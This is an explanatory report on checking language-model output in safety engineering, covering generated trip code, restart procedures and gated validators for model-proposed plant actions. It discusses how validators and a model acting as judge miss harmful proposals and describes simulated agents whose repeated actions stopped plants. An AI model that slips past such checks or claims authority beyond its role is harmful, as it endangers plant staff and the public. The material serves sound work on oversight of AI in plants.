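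A week later, a settings error blacked out 201,000 customers near Birmingham. An engineer had marked an unwanted overcurrent function in a new relay as "not used", but the relay had no such setting. The function stayed active at its factory threshold of 1,000 amperes, and the settings sheet had changed its delay to zero. PB Power notes that the standard tests might have missed this error even if staff had carried them out in full. The error is also closer to what a language model might produce, because "not used" looks like a sensible instruction.

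### From hazards to a table of actions

Trip code and relay settings come at the end of a chain of documents that starts with a hazard analysis, and an error in an early document passes into all the later ones. One hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), lists the losses the owner wants to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the control actions that could create those hazards. On the invented vessel, the loss might be an injury, the hazard might be a pressure above 30 bar, and the unsafe control action might be closing the outlet valve while the feed is open.

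*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested whether a model could link hazards to losses in examples from the STPA handbook. In a nuclear power plant example with 16 possible pairs, the model found all 11 links in the handbook and added three others, for an accuracy of 81.3%. A program that linked every pair would also have found all 11 and scored 69%, so finding every link is weak evidence of the model's ability. Some of the extra links may have been right, because the researchers found clear links that the handbook had left out. The test could not measure whether a model overlooks hazards, because the handbook supplied them.

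*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same method to a hazard-analysis tool that uses a language model. The resulting hazards include citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, mixing in details from another client's system, and losing the links that justify each item. The tool generated this list itself, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements generated by language models with those of experienced engineers. She concludes that models can improve documentation and traceability but should not replace expertise. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) find risks in the tools and in how engineers use them. They propose validation and training, but say that researchers still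 have to measure how well these work.

The next document states the safety requirements. One requirement for the vessel might be that the feed valve shall close within 11 seconds of the pressure reaching 26 bar. In a standard, "shall" marks a binding requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) cites earlier work on cars in which generated requirements used the two words inconsistently. A contractor who reads that the valve "should" close could treat the trip as optional.

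Engineers then write a cause-and-effect table, which programmers and testers both use.

| Cause | Feed valve | When someone may reset the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at 26 bar or more | Close and stay closed | Pressure below 24 bar, signal good |
| Transmitter signal lost | Close and stay closed | Pressure below 24 bar, signal good |

In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), who work for the control-system maker ABB, skip this table and generate a control logic diagram directly from a written description of the plant. They report that with GPT-5, across 65 plant sections, 98.6% of the connections in the main control strategies were correct. Five of 173 alarm values were wrong, because the model either invented a value or missed one in the description.

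Those results are limited evidence about protection. Koziolek and colleagues did not score the "glue logic", the and/or conditions that connect devices and make up most of an interlock. Their library of standard blocks lacked some safety features, so the model sometimes improvised them and sometimes left them out. A language model wrote the plant descriptions, although engineers checked them.

The claimed 94 to 96% saving in labour excludes the time needed to check whether the logic is right. The researchers estimate that this check takes a median of 42.8 minutes per section, and note that manually written logic needs it too. With checking included, a generated section takes about 48 minutes and a manual one 128 to 171, so the saving falls to between 63 and 72%. This is still large, but it depends on reviewers actually doing the check.

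### Control code

Much of this research uses Structured Text, a standard programming language for industrial controllers. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and returned any errors to the language model for correction. They report that the success rate on 40 test files, measured by whether the code compiled, rose from 47% to 72%. The gain came from better prompts, extra training and the grammar checker, before the model checker was used. Code can compile even if a trip limit in it, such as 36 bar, is wrong.

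Newer studies run the generated code. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from the manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA, reports an average pass rate of 72.6% across seven models on 117 small tasks. To pass, a program must satisfy at least 80% of the properties in the test. If the vessel's trip had five properties, a program could violate the one about 26 bar and still pass. In 65 larger tasks, where the code had to work inside an existing project, it earned an average of 52.2 points out of 100 for agreement with a reference program.

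In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant that moves machine parts and workpieces. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. On hard motion tasks, about 65% of its runs violated a safety rule. A typical mistake is to command a gripper to close, wait a fixed time and then lift, without checking that the gripper holds anything. A program for the vessel could similarly assume that the feed valve has closed after 10 seconds, when a stiff valve needs 50.

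Adding verification tools did not consistently help. Kim and colleagues tried four such methods with GPT-5.5, including adapted versions of LLM4PLC and SemaPLC. SemaPLC had outperformed competing methods in its developers' tests, but here it completed 12.5% of the hard motion cases, against 22.9% for the model alone. The adaptations and limited computing resources may partly explain this result. The low scores apply more to large interlocking systems than to the vessel, because a single pressure trip is much simpler than two machines sharing a conveyor.

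### Model checking a four-line trip

The cause-and-effect table for the vessel fits into four lines of Structured Text:

```
IF NOT signal_ok THEN trip := TRUE; END_IF;
IF pressure >= 26.0 THEN trip := TRUE; END_IF;
IF reset AND signal_ok AND pressure < 24.0 THEN trip := FALSE; END_IF;
feed_power := NOT trip;
```

The logic unit runs these lines on every scan and keeps the value of `trip` between scans. The last line controls the power that holds the feed valve open. An engineer wants to prove that whenever the pressure reading is 26 bar or more, the power is off at the end of the scan.

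A model checker is a program that examines every situation the code can reach. The code compares the pressure only with 24 and 26 bar, so three pressure ranges matter. The signal, the reset button and the remembered trip have two values each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases. The pressure is 26 bar or more in eight of them. In those cases, line 2 sets the trip, line 3 can't clear it because the pressure isn't below 24, and line 4 cuts the power. The property therefore holds in all eight, whatever happened on earlier scans.

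Suppose an assistant shortens line 3 to `IF reset THEN trip := FALSE; END_IF;`. The line looks reasonable, and a tester who only raises the pressure will see the valve close. The model checker finds that the property fails in the four high-pressure cases where the reset button is pressed, and it prints one of them as a counterexample. With this code, a reset button that sticks down would disable the trip.

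One property is seldom enough. A program consisting only of `feed_power := FALSE;` would satisfy the first property, but the plant could never run. The engineer needs a second property to rule out trips without a cause, and a third to keep the feed shut until somebody resets it.

Real programs contain timers, counters and many more inputs, so a tool can't always list the cases one by one. Some tools check only a fixed number of scans. At ten scans a second, a check of 100 scans covers 10 seconds and would miss a counter that overflows after a month. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes an open-source tool that can prove a property for any number of scans by induction. In the simplest form, the tool shows that the property holds at the start and that, if it holds after one scan, it holds after the next.

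The proof doesn't establish whether 26 bar is the right limit. If both the code and the property contain 36 bar, the check still succeeds. Kim and colleagues found this kind of error in a generated program that had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The program waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before releasing it, so the workpiece was never released. The generated properties contained the same error, so the program passed. People also write wrong properties. Engineers who audited the 117 tasks for Tu and colleagues found defects in the reference checks for 43 of them.

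An engineer can reduce this danger by checking for the hazard itself, a pressure above 30 bar. That requires a simple model of the vessel, in which the pressure climbs 1.1 bar during the 11-second shutdown. The checker then rejects any limit above 28.9 bar, including 36. But this proof depends on the model being accurate, and a valve that takes 50 seconds to close would invalidate it.

### Relay settings

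Researchers have published much less about language models and relay settings. *Fast Searching of Extreme Operating Conditions for Relay Protection Setting Calculation* (2025) explains that engineers usually coordinate neighbouring relays level by level because optimizing a whole network takes too long. It uses machine learning, but not a language model, to find the extreme operating conditions that the calculation needs. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) lists choosing a relay setting among the field's engineering decisions and calls it an open question whether language-model agents can do such work.

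An ordinary program can check that a proposed threshold is above the highest expected load and below the smallest fault current, and that the next relay waits long enough. The setting at Wimbledon would have passed these checks, because 0.85 was correct for the relay on the settings sheet. Exposing the error required a test of the relay in the panel. An input current of 1.22 amperes, equivalent to 1,460 on the line, would have made that relay trip. PB Power recommends a formal test of this kind to prove that the protection doesn't restrict the load a circuit must carry.

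### Approval before and after loading

Tool qualification means gathering evidence that an engineering tool is fit for its use in a safety project. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as a text editor, produce nothing that can affect the code. A T2 tool, such as a model checker, can miss an error but can't add one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that becomes part of the safety program.

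An assistant that drafts trip code fits best in T3, where developers need either evidence that the tool meets its specification or other measures to control its errors. A compiler's specification is the language standard, which defines what each statement must do, but a language model has no comparable document. Developers would therefore have to verify every draft as if the model had no record of reliability. They would then depend on the model checker and the test equipment, which are much easier to qualify.

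*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models by how independently the model works, how much harm an error could do, and how visible the error is in the output. A mistake in the vessel's trip could be very harmful, but the trip is only four lines of code, so an engineer would probably spot it. An engineer could easily miss a mistake in a 500-page set of interlocks.

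After verification, an independent assessor examines the evidence. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Another person may be enough at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires a separate organization. If the assessor uses the model that wrote the code to check it, the code and the check share a likely cause of failure, like an alarm and a trip that rely on the same transmitter.

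Staff run the factory acceptance test before the equipment goes to the site. They replace the transmitter with a signal generator and test every row of the cause-and-effect table. For the vessel, they would simulate 25.9 bar, then 26.0, then press reset at 27, which would expose the faulty reset line. On site, they repeat the test with the real transmitter and time the valve. The expected results must come from the approved requirements. If an assistant derives them from its own code, and that code trips at 36 bar instead of 26, the test sheet will list 36 bar as the correct result.

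Management of change means repeating these steps whenever someone alters the logic or replaces a device. The late relay order at Wimbledon was such a change, and in a proper review, someone would have checked whether the new relay had the same rating. The SemaPLC software applies a strict version of this rule to code. Any edit cancels all earlier check results because, as Tu and colleagues explain, even a small edit to a starting value can affect several checks. The software also compares the delivered file with the version that compiled successfully.

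### Can verification make a generated draft acceptable?

Those who would accept generated drafts argue that it doesn't matter who or what wrote the code once it has passed every check. They point out that the finished trip is deterministic and that engineers also make mistakes, including ones that affected the grid company's customers in London and Birmingham. For the vessel, this argument is convincing if a person takes the 26-bar property from the approved requirements and the 30-bar limit from the data sheet, because the model checker will then reject a wrong draft whether a person or a language model wrote it.

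The opposing view is that reviewers will miss plausible errors, especially when most of the text is right. In the ABB test, there were about 34 correct alarm values for every wrong one. At the same error rate, a plant with 2,000 generated values would have about 58 wrong. Assuming reviewers caught 90% of them, about six would remain, though the real catch rate could be higher or lower. Wimbledon shows that people can overlook even a direct contradiction between two documents when the work is late. Thomas and Wagner warn against both over-relying on language models and rejecting them without good reason.

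Both sides could agree to require full verification, but that requirement is easiest to meet where a model saves the least work. An engineer can write the four-line trip in a few minutes. A model could save much more work on big interlocking systems, but the case for using one there is currently weakest, because someone has to write hundreds of properties independently and models have made the most errors on these systems.

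A model could also check engineers' documents instead of drafting them. *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) describes a system from the company uc2c.ai that compares plant drawings, hazard studies and change records and flags discrepancies, with links to the evidence. Such a tool might have flagged the mismatch at Wimbledon, where one document listed a 5-ampere relay and another a 1-ampere relay.

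## How should a procedure written by an assistant be checked before use?

Engineers can test a trip's code on a bench, but an error in a procedure may go unnoticed until someone follows it and opens a valve by mistake. Plants therefore check procedures on paper, in simulators and by walking through the steps on site before use. An assistant's draft needs much the same checks, which plants were using long before language models existed.

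### How plants check procedures that people write

In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards had nuclear plants rewrite their emergency procedures. Its guidelines, NUREG-0899 (1982), call for verification and validation. Verification compares the text with the documents it is based on, such as the technical analysis and the plant's guide for procedure writers. Validation tests whether shift staff can carry out the steps on the real equipment, for instance by trying them in a simulator or walking through them in the plant. One of the checks is whether each control has the same name in the procedure as on its label.

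Each plant turned this into its own programme. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts has a 49-page programme, PNPS Procedure 1.3.4-13, which covers source documents, checklists, the checkers' qualifications and how staff resolve discrepancies. At Nine Mile Point in New York, the programme for the NMP-1 reactor applies to new emergency procedures and to any revision that significantly affects their technical or editorial content.

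Despite these programmes, the NRC reported in 1989 that emergency procedures at the 29 plants it had inspected still had many problems. It traced most of them to the writers' guides, to how plants produced and checked the procedures, and to training. Under a later review plan, the NRC expects applicants to describe how they will verify and validate their emergency procedures and train operators to use them.

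The US process safety rule mentioned earlier, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), requires chemical plants to have written procedures for every phase of operation, including emergency shutdown and the startup that follows one. The employer must certify each year that these procedures are current and accurate. Before changing a procedure, the employer must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, how long the change will last and who has to authorize it. The employer must also train the affected staff before startup.

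The rule doesn't prescribe a method for verifying a procedure, and its paragraphs on procedures and change don't require someone other than the author to check it. A plant that follows the rule should already have a restart procedure, so an assistant's version would normally be a change to an approved document.

Electrical staff use a shorter routine to check switching orders, the numbered lists of switches and breakers that a crew operates to take a line out of service. The sequence matters because an ordinary disconnector, a switch that leaves a visible gap in the circuit, can't safely interrupt a heavy current, so the crew has to open the breaker first. Commonly, one qualified person writes the order and another checks every step against an up-to-date diagram of the network. In the field, the crew reads the label on each device before touching it.

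### What makes a check independent

EFCOG's *Joint Review* (2024), a presentation on AI by a group of US Department of Energy contractors, lists "Independent review required" as a general precaution. A check of a procedure is independent if whatever caused a mistake in the draft is unlikely to affect the check too. That depends on who does the check, which documents they use and what method they follow.

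The checker should know the plant and should not have written the prompt or edited the draft. It also helps if the checker writes down what must be true before the feed opens, and only then reads the draft. Otherwise, a fluent explanation from the assistant may shape what the checker looks for.

Even a different person can miss a great deal when checking the procedure against the same documents the assistant used. If the assistant worked from maintenance notes and an equipment list, the checker should use the current piping and instrument diagram, the cause-and-effect table and any bypass permits. An error in the equipment list will then contradict these documents. Most of them should exist, because the US rule requires plants to keep piping diagrams, safe operating limits and information about interlocks.

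How a procedure is checked matters because people can't find some errors by reading, however many of them check. Two engineers who compare a draft with a diagram will both approve a valve label that matches the diagram but not the label on the pipe. Someone who walks to the valve will see the mismatch.

A second language model can review the procedure quickly and at low cost, but if it gets the same documents, it may well repeat the first model's errors. Both models will take a wrong valve number from the same list, and if nobody supplied the bypass permit, neither has any information that the trip is on bypass. Models from different companies are also trained on overlapping text, so both may follow a common pattern where this plant needs an exception. Having the draft in its input may also steer the second model towards agreement.

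A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If the misses have nothing to do with the cause of the error, the share of drafts that still have an error after review is:

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Now suppose half of the errors come from the shared documents, and the reviewer misses all of those:

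0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.011, or about 1 in 91

That is 5.5 times as many. Shared causes had the same effect on the vessel's three transmitters. A second model can still catch a skipped step or a wrong unit, so it may be worth running, but it shouldn't replace a check against other documents.

### A restart procedure with two errors

Suppose the outlet of the invented vessel has blocked and the trip has shut the feed. Staff let the pressure down to zero, close a hand valve in the outlet line, HV-21, and clean out the blockage. A technician also replaces the trip's transmitter, with the trip on bypass under a permit. The shift supervisor asks an assistant for a restart procedure. Working from the maintenance notes and an old equipment list, it produces this:

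1. Open the outlet hand valve, HV-12.
2. Press the trip reset.
3. Open the feed.
4. Bring the pressure to 20 bar and wait until it is steady.
5. Remove the trip bypass.

The bypass on the high-pressure trip should be removed before the feed opens, but the draft removes it afterward. A high-pressure trip doesn't need to be bypassed during startup. The draft's order looks natural because plants often bypass low-flow and low-pressure trips then, when those readings are bound to be low. The draft also gives the wrong valve number, since HV-12 is on the neighboring vessel.

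If the crew opens HV-12, this vessel's outlet stays shut. Once the feed opens, the pressure rises 0.1 bar per second. It passes 20 bar after 200 seconds, sets off the alarm at 240 seconds and reaches the design limit at 300. The pressure is never steady at 20 bar, so the operator never gets to step 5 and the trip stays on bypass. With the trip in service, the wrong valve number would only cause another shutdown, at 260 seconds.

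A reviewer who compares the draft with the bypass permit should see that the bypass has to end before the feed opens. The current piping diagram shows that the outlet valve is HV-21, not HV-12 as the draft says. But a reviewer who uses the assistant's old equipment list will find HV-12 listed as the outlet valve and approve the error.

A program can check the sequence against interlock rules. It goes through the steps in order, keeps track of the state of each item, and applies a rule such as "the feed may open only if the trip is not on bypass". After step 2, the trip is reset but the bypass is still on, so the program rejects step 3. It would catch the wrong valve number only if someone had also written a rule that HV-21 must be open. Interlock tables often leave out hand valves, because many of them have no position sensor. (How well automated checks of this kind perform in experiments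 is a subject for the next section.)

A simulated restart can fail to reveal the missing trip and the wrong valve number. If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, the pressure rises to 20 bar and stays there, so the trip is never needed and the draft passes. To expose the missing trip, the tester has to block the outlet during step 4, while the bypass is still on. The simulated pressure then passes 26 bar with the feed open and reaches 30 bar 100 seconds after the blockage. Even this test misses the wrong valve number if the simulator has no hand valves, because whoever enters the steps will treat step 1 as "outlet open".

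In a field walk-through, an operator takes the draft to the vessel and points to each item without operating it. The operator stops at step 1 because the label on the outlet valve reads HV-21, which doesn't match the draft. It is easier to miss that the draft removes the bypass too late, because every step can physically be carried out in the order given, though an experienced operator might still question it.

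| Check | Bypass removed too late | Wrong valve number |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other documents | Caught, using the bypass permit | Caught, if the piping diagram is current |
| Interlock rules | Caught | Missed, unless a rule covers HV-21 |
| Simulation | Caught only if the tester adds a blockage | Missed, if the simulator has no hand valves |
| Field walk-through | Possibly caught | Caught |

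Comparing documents catches both errors and takes little effort, so it is a sensible place to start. But it depends on the plant's drawings being right. If staff relabelled the valves last month and nobody updated the diagram, only the walk-through will find the mistake.

### When an approval lapses

After correcting the draft, the supervisor approves that exact text for a specific state of the plant. The approval does not cover the prompt or the assistant. If a technician asks the assistant for the procedure again, the new answer may differ, and one changed digit in a valve number can reintroduce the wrong valve. The crew should therefore work from the approved copy, identified by its document number and revision.

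That copy should list the revision of every document the checkers used and the conditions they assumed. For the restart, these might be revision 7 of the piping diagram, zero pressure, a tested transmitter and a closed HV-21. If the engineering office issues revision 8, the approval lapses until someone has checked whether the new revision affects any of the steps. The plant can also change while the documents stay the same. If a technician removes the outlet control valve for repair after the supervisor has approved the restart, the procedure no longer applies. The supervisor should therefore check that the plant still meets the listed conditions immediately before step 1, and again after any long interruption or change of shift.

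The US rule requires some of this. A new transmitter that meets the original design specification counts as a "replacement in kind" and doesn't need management of change. Installing a different type does need it, and the employer must update any procedure the change affects. After a modification that changes the plant's safety information, a pre-startup review must confirm that the procedures are in place and adequate before hazardous chemicals enter the process. The annual certification is too infrequent to catch a change on the day it is made.

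### When there is no time to check

On the vessel, the alarm comes 20 seconds before the trip, which isn't enough time even to find the piping diagram. An operator with so little time should follow the approved emergency procedure, even if an assistant offers a new one that seems to fit the situation better. Nobody has checked the new procedure, and the operator can't check it in 20 seconds.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plants organized their emergency procedures by event, so operators had to diagnose what had happened before they could choose the right one. After the accident, plants moved towards procedures organized by symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that operators could begin before they knew the cause. Symptom-based procedures remove one reason to ask an assistant for a diagnosis in the first few minutes of an emergency.

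One objection is that the approved procedure may not fit the conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, a series of posts by a process safety practitioner, argues that no written procedure covers every condition, and that strict compliance becomes dangerous if it prevents an intelligent response. It also says that language models are weakest when conditions are truly new. The series doesn't test this last claim, and Alhazmi's simulated runs give some reason to doubt it, at least for faults that a simulator can represent.

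The objection matters less for the vessel, because the operator can always shut the feed and then take an hour to review a new procedure. It matters more for a reactor, which needs cooling after it shuts down, and for a grid, which can't simply be switched off. In those cases, someone may have to improvise. US nuclear regulations allow a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the departure is needed to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator has to approve the departure. An assistant could still help by finding the right approved procedure, since the operator can check a document's number and revision in a few seconds.

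### Generated switching orders

Software can generate switching orders without a language model. The Energy Central industry post *Can AI Replace ADMS in the Ops Center?* describes how an advanced distribution management system (ADMS), the software utilities use to run local grids, produces them from a model of the network's current operating state. A language model is worth the additional checking only if it offers something this software does not.

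In extreme weather, some utilities switch off power lines so that they can't start wildfires. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose further lines to open in response, using plans calculated by an optimization program. The model must write its plan in a fixed format that software can read and verify, and it may only open lines, up to a set number. No plan can therefore close a breaker onto a faulted line, but opening the wrong line could still black out customers.

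In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent proposes a repair to a failing grid, such as disconnecting a line or adjusting a generator. Software applies the repair to a model of the grid and calculates the voltages and the load on each line. A voltage more than 5% from its nominal value or a line loaded above its limit counts as a violation. The agent's developers ran this loop of diagnosis, repair and verification on 39 scenarios using small standard test grids.

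A calculation of this kind shows whether the grid can carry its load after the switching, but not whether the crew opens the breaker before the disconnector, whether people are working on the line, or whether the label on the panel matches the order. To catch those errors, utilities still need the second person with a current diagram and the crew member who reads the label.

### Assistants that plants already use

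The best-documented case is the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, whose owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses an assistant called Neutron to search the plant's records. Atomic Canyon, a local startup, developed Neutron, which runs on computers at the site. According to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026), the plant has over 9,000 procedures, and all 1,300 workers had access to the tool by the autumn of 2025. PG&E estimates that a 12-person team investigating a safety valve could use it to gather the documents in 40 days instead of 180. This estimate covers only one kind of job and does not measure accuracy.

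In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), a PG&E vice president calls the tool a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". If it fails to find something, workers go back to searching the databases and paper files themselves. Its summaries can be wrong, but they don't alter the documents, so a worker who opens the procedure still reads the approved text. The remaining danger is that the tool finds the wrong document, such as an old revision or the procedure for the plant's other reactor.

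A consultant to the plant's independent safety committee saw a demonstration of the tool in December 2025. According to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026), PG&E emphasized that people make the decisions and validate the tool's output. The consultant had no significant safety concerns but advised the committee to review the plans frequently. Frequent review seems wise because executives at the plant and at Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in plant operations.

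Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, wanted a chatbot to answer staff questions. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024) explains that models of the time knew too little about nuclear plants for daily work, so the project compared direct answers with ones based on passages retrieved from documents. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected ChatGPT to a laboratory loop that uses electric heaters in place of reactor fuel. ChatGPT gives operators analysis and safety recommendations, while a PLC handles the essential interlocks.

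Another post in the *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* series gives the example of a model that turns disorganized notes into a whole, readable startup procedure for a chemical reactor. Operations management then has to formally accept the procedure and train people to use it. The post suggests that professionals ask whether they would sign the document knowing that an investigator might read it after an accident. This question helps decide who is responsible, but it doesn't catch errors the reviewer has missed, such as a wrong valve number.

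Studies of quality can have the same weakness. In *Human Evaluation of Procedural Knowledge Graph Extraction from Text* (2024), researchers had a model extract the steps of a procedure from a text and asked people to rate whether the steps were accurate, relevant and detailed enough to carry out. Such ratings can identify a vague or muddled procedure, but the vessel's restart draft would probably score well on all three, because HV-12 reads as clearly as HV-21. To measure the errors that matter in a plant, researchers would have to count wrong labels, missing conditions and steps in the wrong order, using drawings the model had not seen.

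## How well do automated checks catch bad proposals from a model?

A crew can take an afternoon to check a restart procedure, but when a pump fails in a running plant, advice may be useful for only a few minutes. Researchers have therefore tried using software to check a model's proposals. In simulated plants, such checks have helped the weakest models most and made little difference to stronger ones. They can also miss a harmful series of actions if each action is acceptable by itself.

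### Propose, check, then act

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software assembles a prompt from the plant's current state, the detected fault and relevant facts about the equipment. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. An accepted action goes to the ordinary control system. After a rejection, the software adds the reason to the prompt and asks the model again. If the model runs out of attempts, a fallback that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

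Suppose the outlet of the invented vessel blocks only partly, so the pressure rises by 0.01 bar per second instead of 0.1. The trip will act after 10 minutes, which leaves time to consult a model. The controller has already opened the outlet valve fully, so the remedy is to reduce the feed. The model instead proposes lowering the set point from 20 to 19.5 bar. This sounds sensible but does nothing, because the valve can't open any further. A useful rejection would include the facts that the valve is fully open and that the pressure will still reach 26 bar. Vyas and colleagues expect a specific reason like this to lead to a good proposal much faster than a bare refusal.

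Retries help some models more than others. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, asked models to find a route from a fault state to normal operation through a network of permitted steps, and a program checked each route. On the largest networks, with 25 states, GPT-4o-mini found a valid route on the first attempt in 85% of cases and within five retries in all of them. A Llama model with about 3 billion parameters improved only from 25% to 30%. Several models kept proposing routes they had already tried, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

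### Four kinds of validator

The simplest validator is a rule check, which compares the proposal with written facts about the plant. It can reject a proposal that names a valve that doesn't exist or sets a value outside the permitted range. Rule checks are fast and repeatable, but they don't calculate what an action will do, so the useless proposal passes if the vessel's rules permit set points from 19.5 to 20.5 bar.

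Rules can also limit what a model can do in the first place. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for grid control rooms that can call only analysis tools on an approved list, for a limited number of steps. An operator must approve any action with an effect outside the analysis. The surrounding software inserts the figures into the assistant's answers, so the model can't mistype a voltage. These limits hold however badly the model performs, but the assistant could still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure.

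A digital twin can check the consequences of a proposal. The validator copies the plant's current state into a simulation, applies the proposal and runs the simulation forward. For the vessel, the simulation would show the pressure reaching 26 bar despite the new set point, but only if it includes the blocked outlet. If it models the outlet as clear, it predicts a steady 19.5 bar and the validator accepts the proposal.

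The third option is to use a second model to check the proposal. This requires no simulator and might detect that the outlet valve is fully open, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Language models can also be poor at estimating physical effects. In the 2025 heater experiments by Vyas and Mercangöz, a model's temperature prediction was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. The true temperature rose by only about half a degree in between.

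The last kind combines several checks in a fixed order, as a series of gates that a proposal must pass.

### The gates in ADMITBench

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven such stages for judging an industrial assistant's advice. It evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful action. The model has to submit a structured record of the action, the suspected fault, the evidence, the checks already made, its authority to act, its confidence and how to reverse the action. Software then compares the record with a file of rules and data for that plant.

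| Stage | What it checks | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and its references exist | Rejects a command to valve HV-99, which the plant doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent | Rejects a proposal based on an hour-old pressure reading |
| T2 | The record addresses the hazard that matters | Rejects a plan that discusses product quality and ignores the rising pressure |
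| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure | Rejects a request to bypass the trip |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable | Rejects the 19.5-bar set point because the pressure still reaches 26 bar |
| T5 | Which of the remaining actions is most useful | Prefers reducing the feed to stopping it |
| T6 | A reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Keeps the record and the reason for each result |

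Only the first five gates, T0 to T4, can reject an action. T5 ranks the actions that have passed, and T6 keeps an audit trail. An action that fails any of the first five gates gets no score, so a good result elsewhere can't make up for the failure. The software scores the actions that pass using a weighted average of evidence (0.15), understanding of the hazard (0.15), admissibility (0.20), physical consequences (0.30) and usefulness (0.20). If it scored every action this way, one that broke the plant's procedure but was otherwise perfect could still score 0.80.

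The permitted actions depend on the model's role. An adviser may explain and recommend checks, a supervised system may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous system may act within a fixed range. A claim in the model's output that the situation requires more authority doesn't change these limits. In any role, the correct response can be to wait, ask someone to verify a reading, or hand the decision to a person. If the vessel's two transmitters disagreed, for instance, a request to inspect them might pass the automated checks, but a new set point would fail.

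Misra and colleagues don't report how any model performs on the gates. Their first release covers two example plants, a reactor and a distillation column. They say a pass is not a safety certificate, and the verdict also depends on engineers entering the right data.

### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz compared these approaches in *OperAItor*, using a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The 20 scenarios include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a loss of cooling and a pressure sensor that reads low. Without an agent, 18 of them end in a plant stop. The 11 protection functions stay active throughout.

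Four small language models each ran through the scenarios under five settings. In the first, software checked only that a command existed and was within range. The other four added either the same model acting as a judge, a digital twin, gates T0 to T3, or gates T0 to T4. A model could make up to four proposals per decision. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Model | No validator | Model as judge | Digital twin | Gates T0 to T3 | Gates T0 to T4 |
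|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the top row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it normally made one decision per fault and another only if a serious new alarm sounded or another pump failed.

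According to the abstract, validated agents reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 for the three larger models. Without a validator, those models reduced them to 7 when they made one decision per fault. Their average across all validated settings was 6.8, so most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Gates T0 to T3 helped GPT-5 nano and slightly hurt Qwen, but each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

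Validators mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. The digital twin and gates T0 to T3 each reduced its stops from 9 to 5. When hydrogen could no longer escape from the reactor properly, the unvalidated agent kept reducing production and changing the pressure set point. It drained a drum in the distillation section and stopped the plant after the original fault had ended. In another scenario, the agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which made the control system withdraw even more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. With the digital twin, the plant survived both faults. The repeated-decision runs also used a different diagnosis method and different feedback, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason for the larger effect.

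The model as judge did worst overall. It increased stops for Llama and for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions, and made little or no difference elsewhere. With repeated decisions, it approved some actions that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped.

### Catching errors or prompting better answers?

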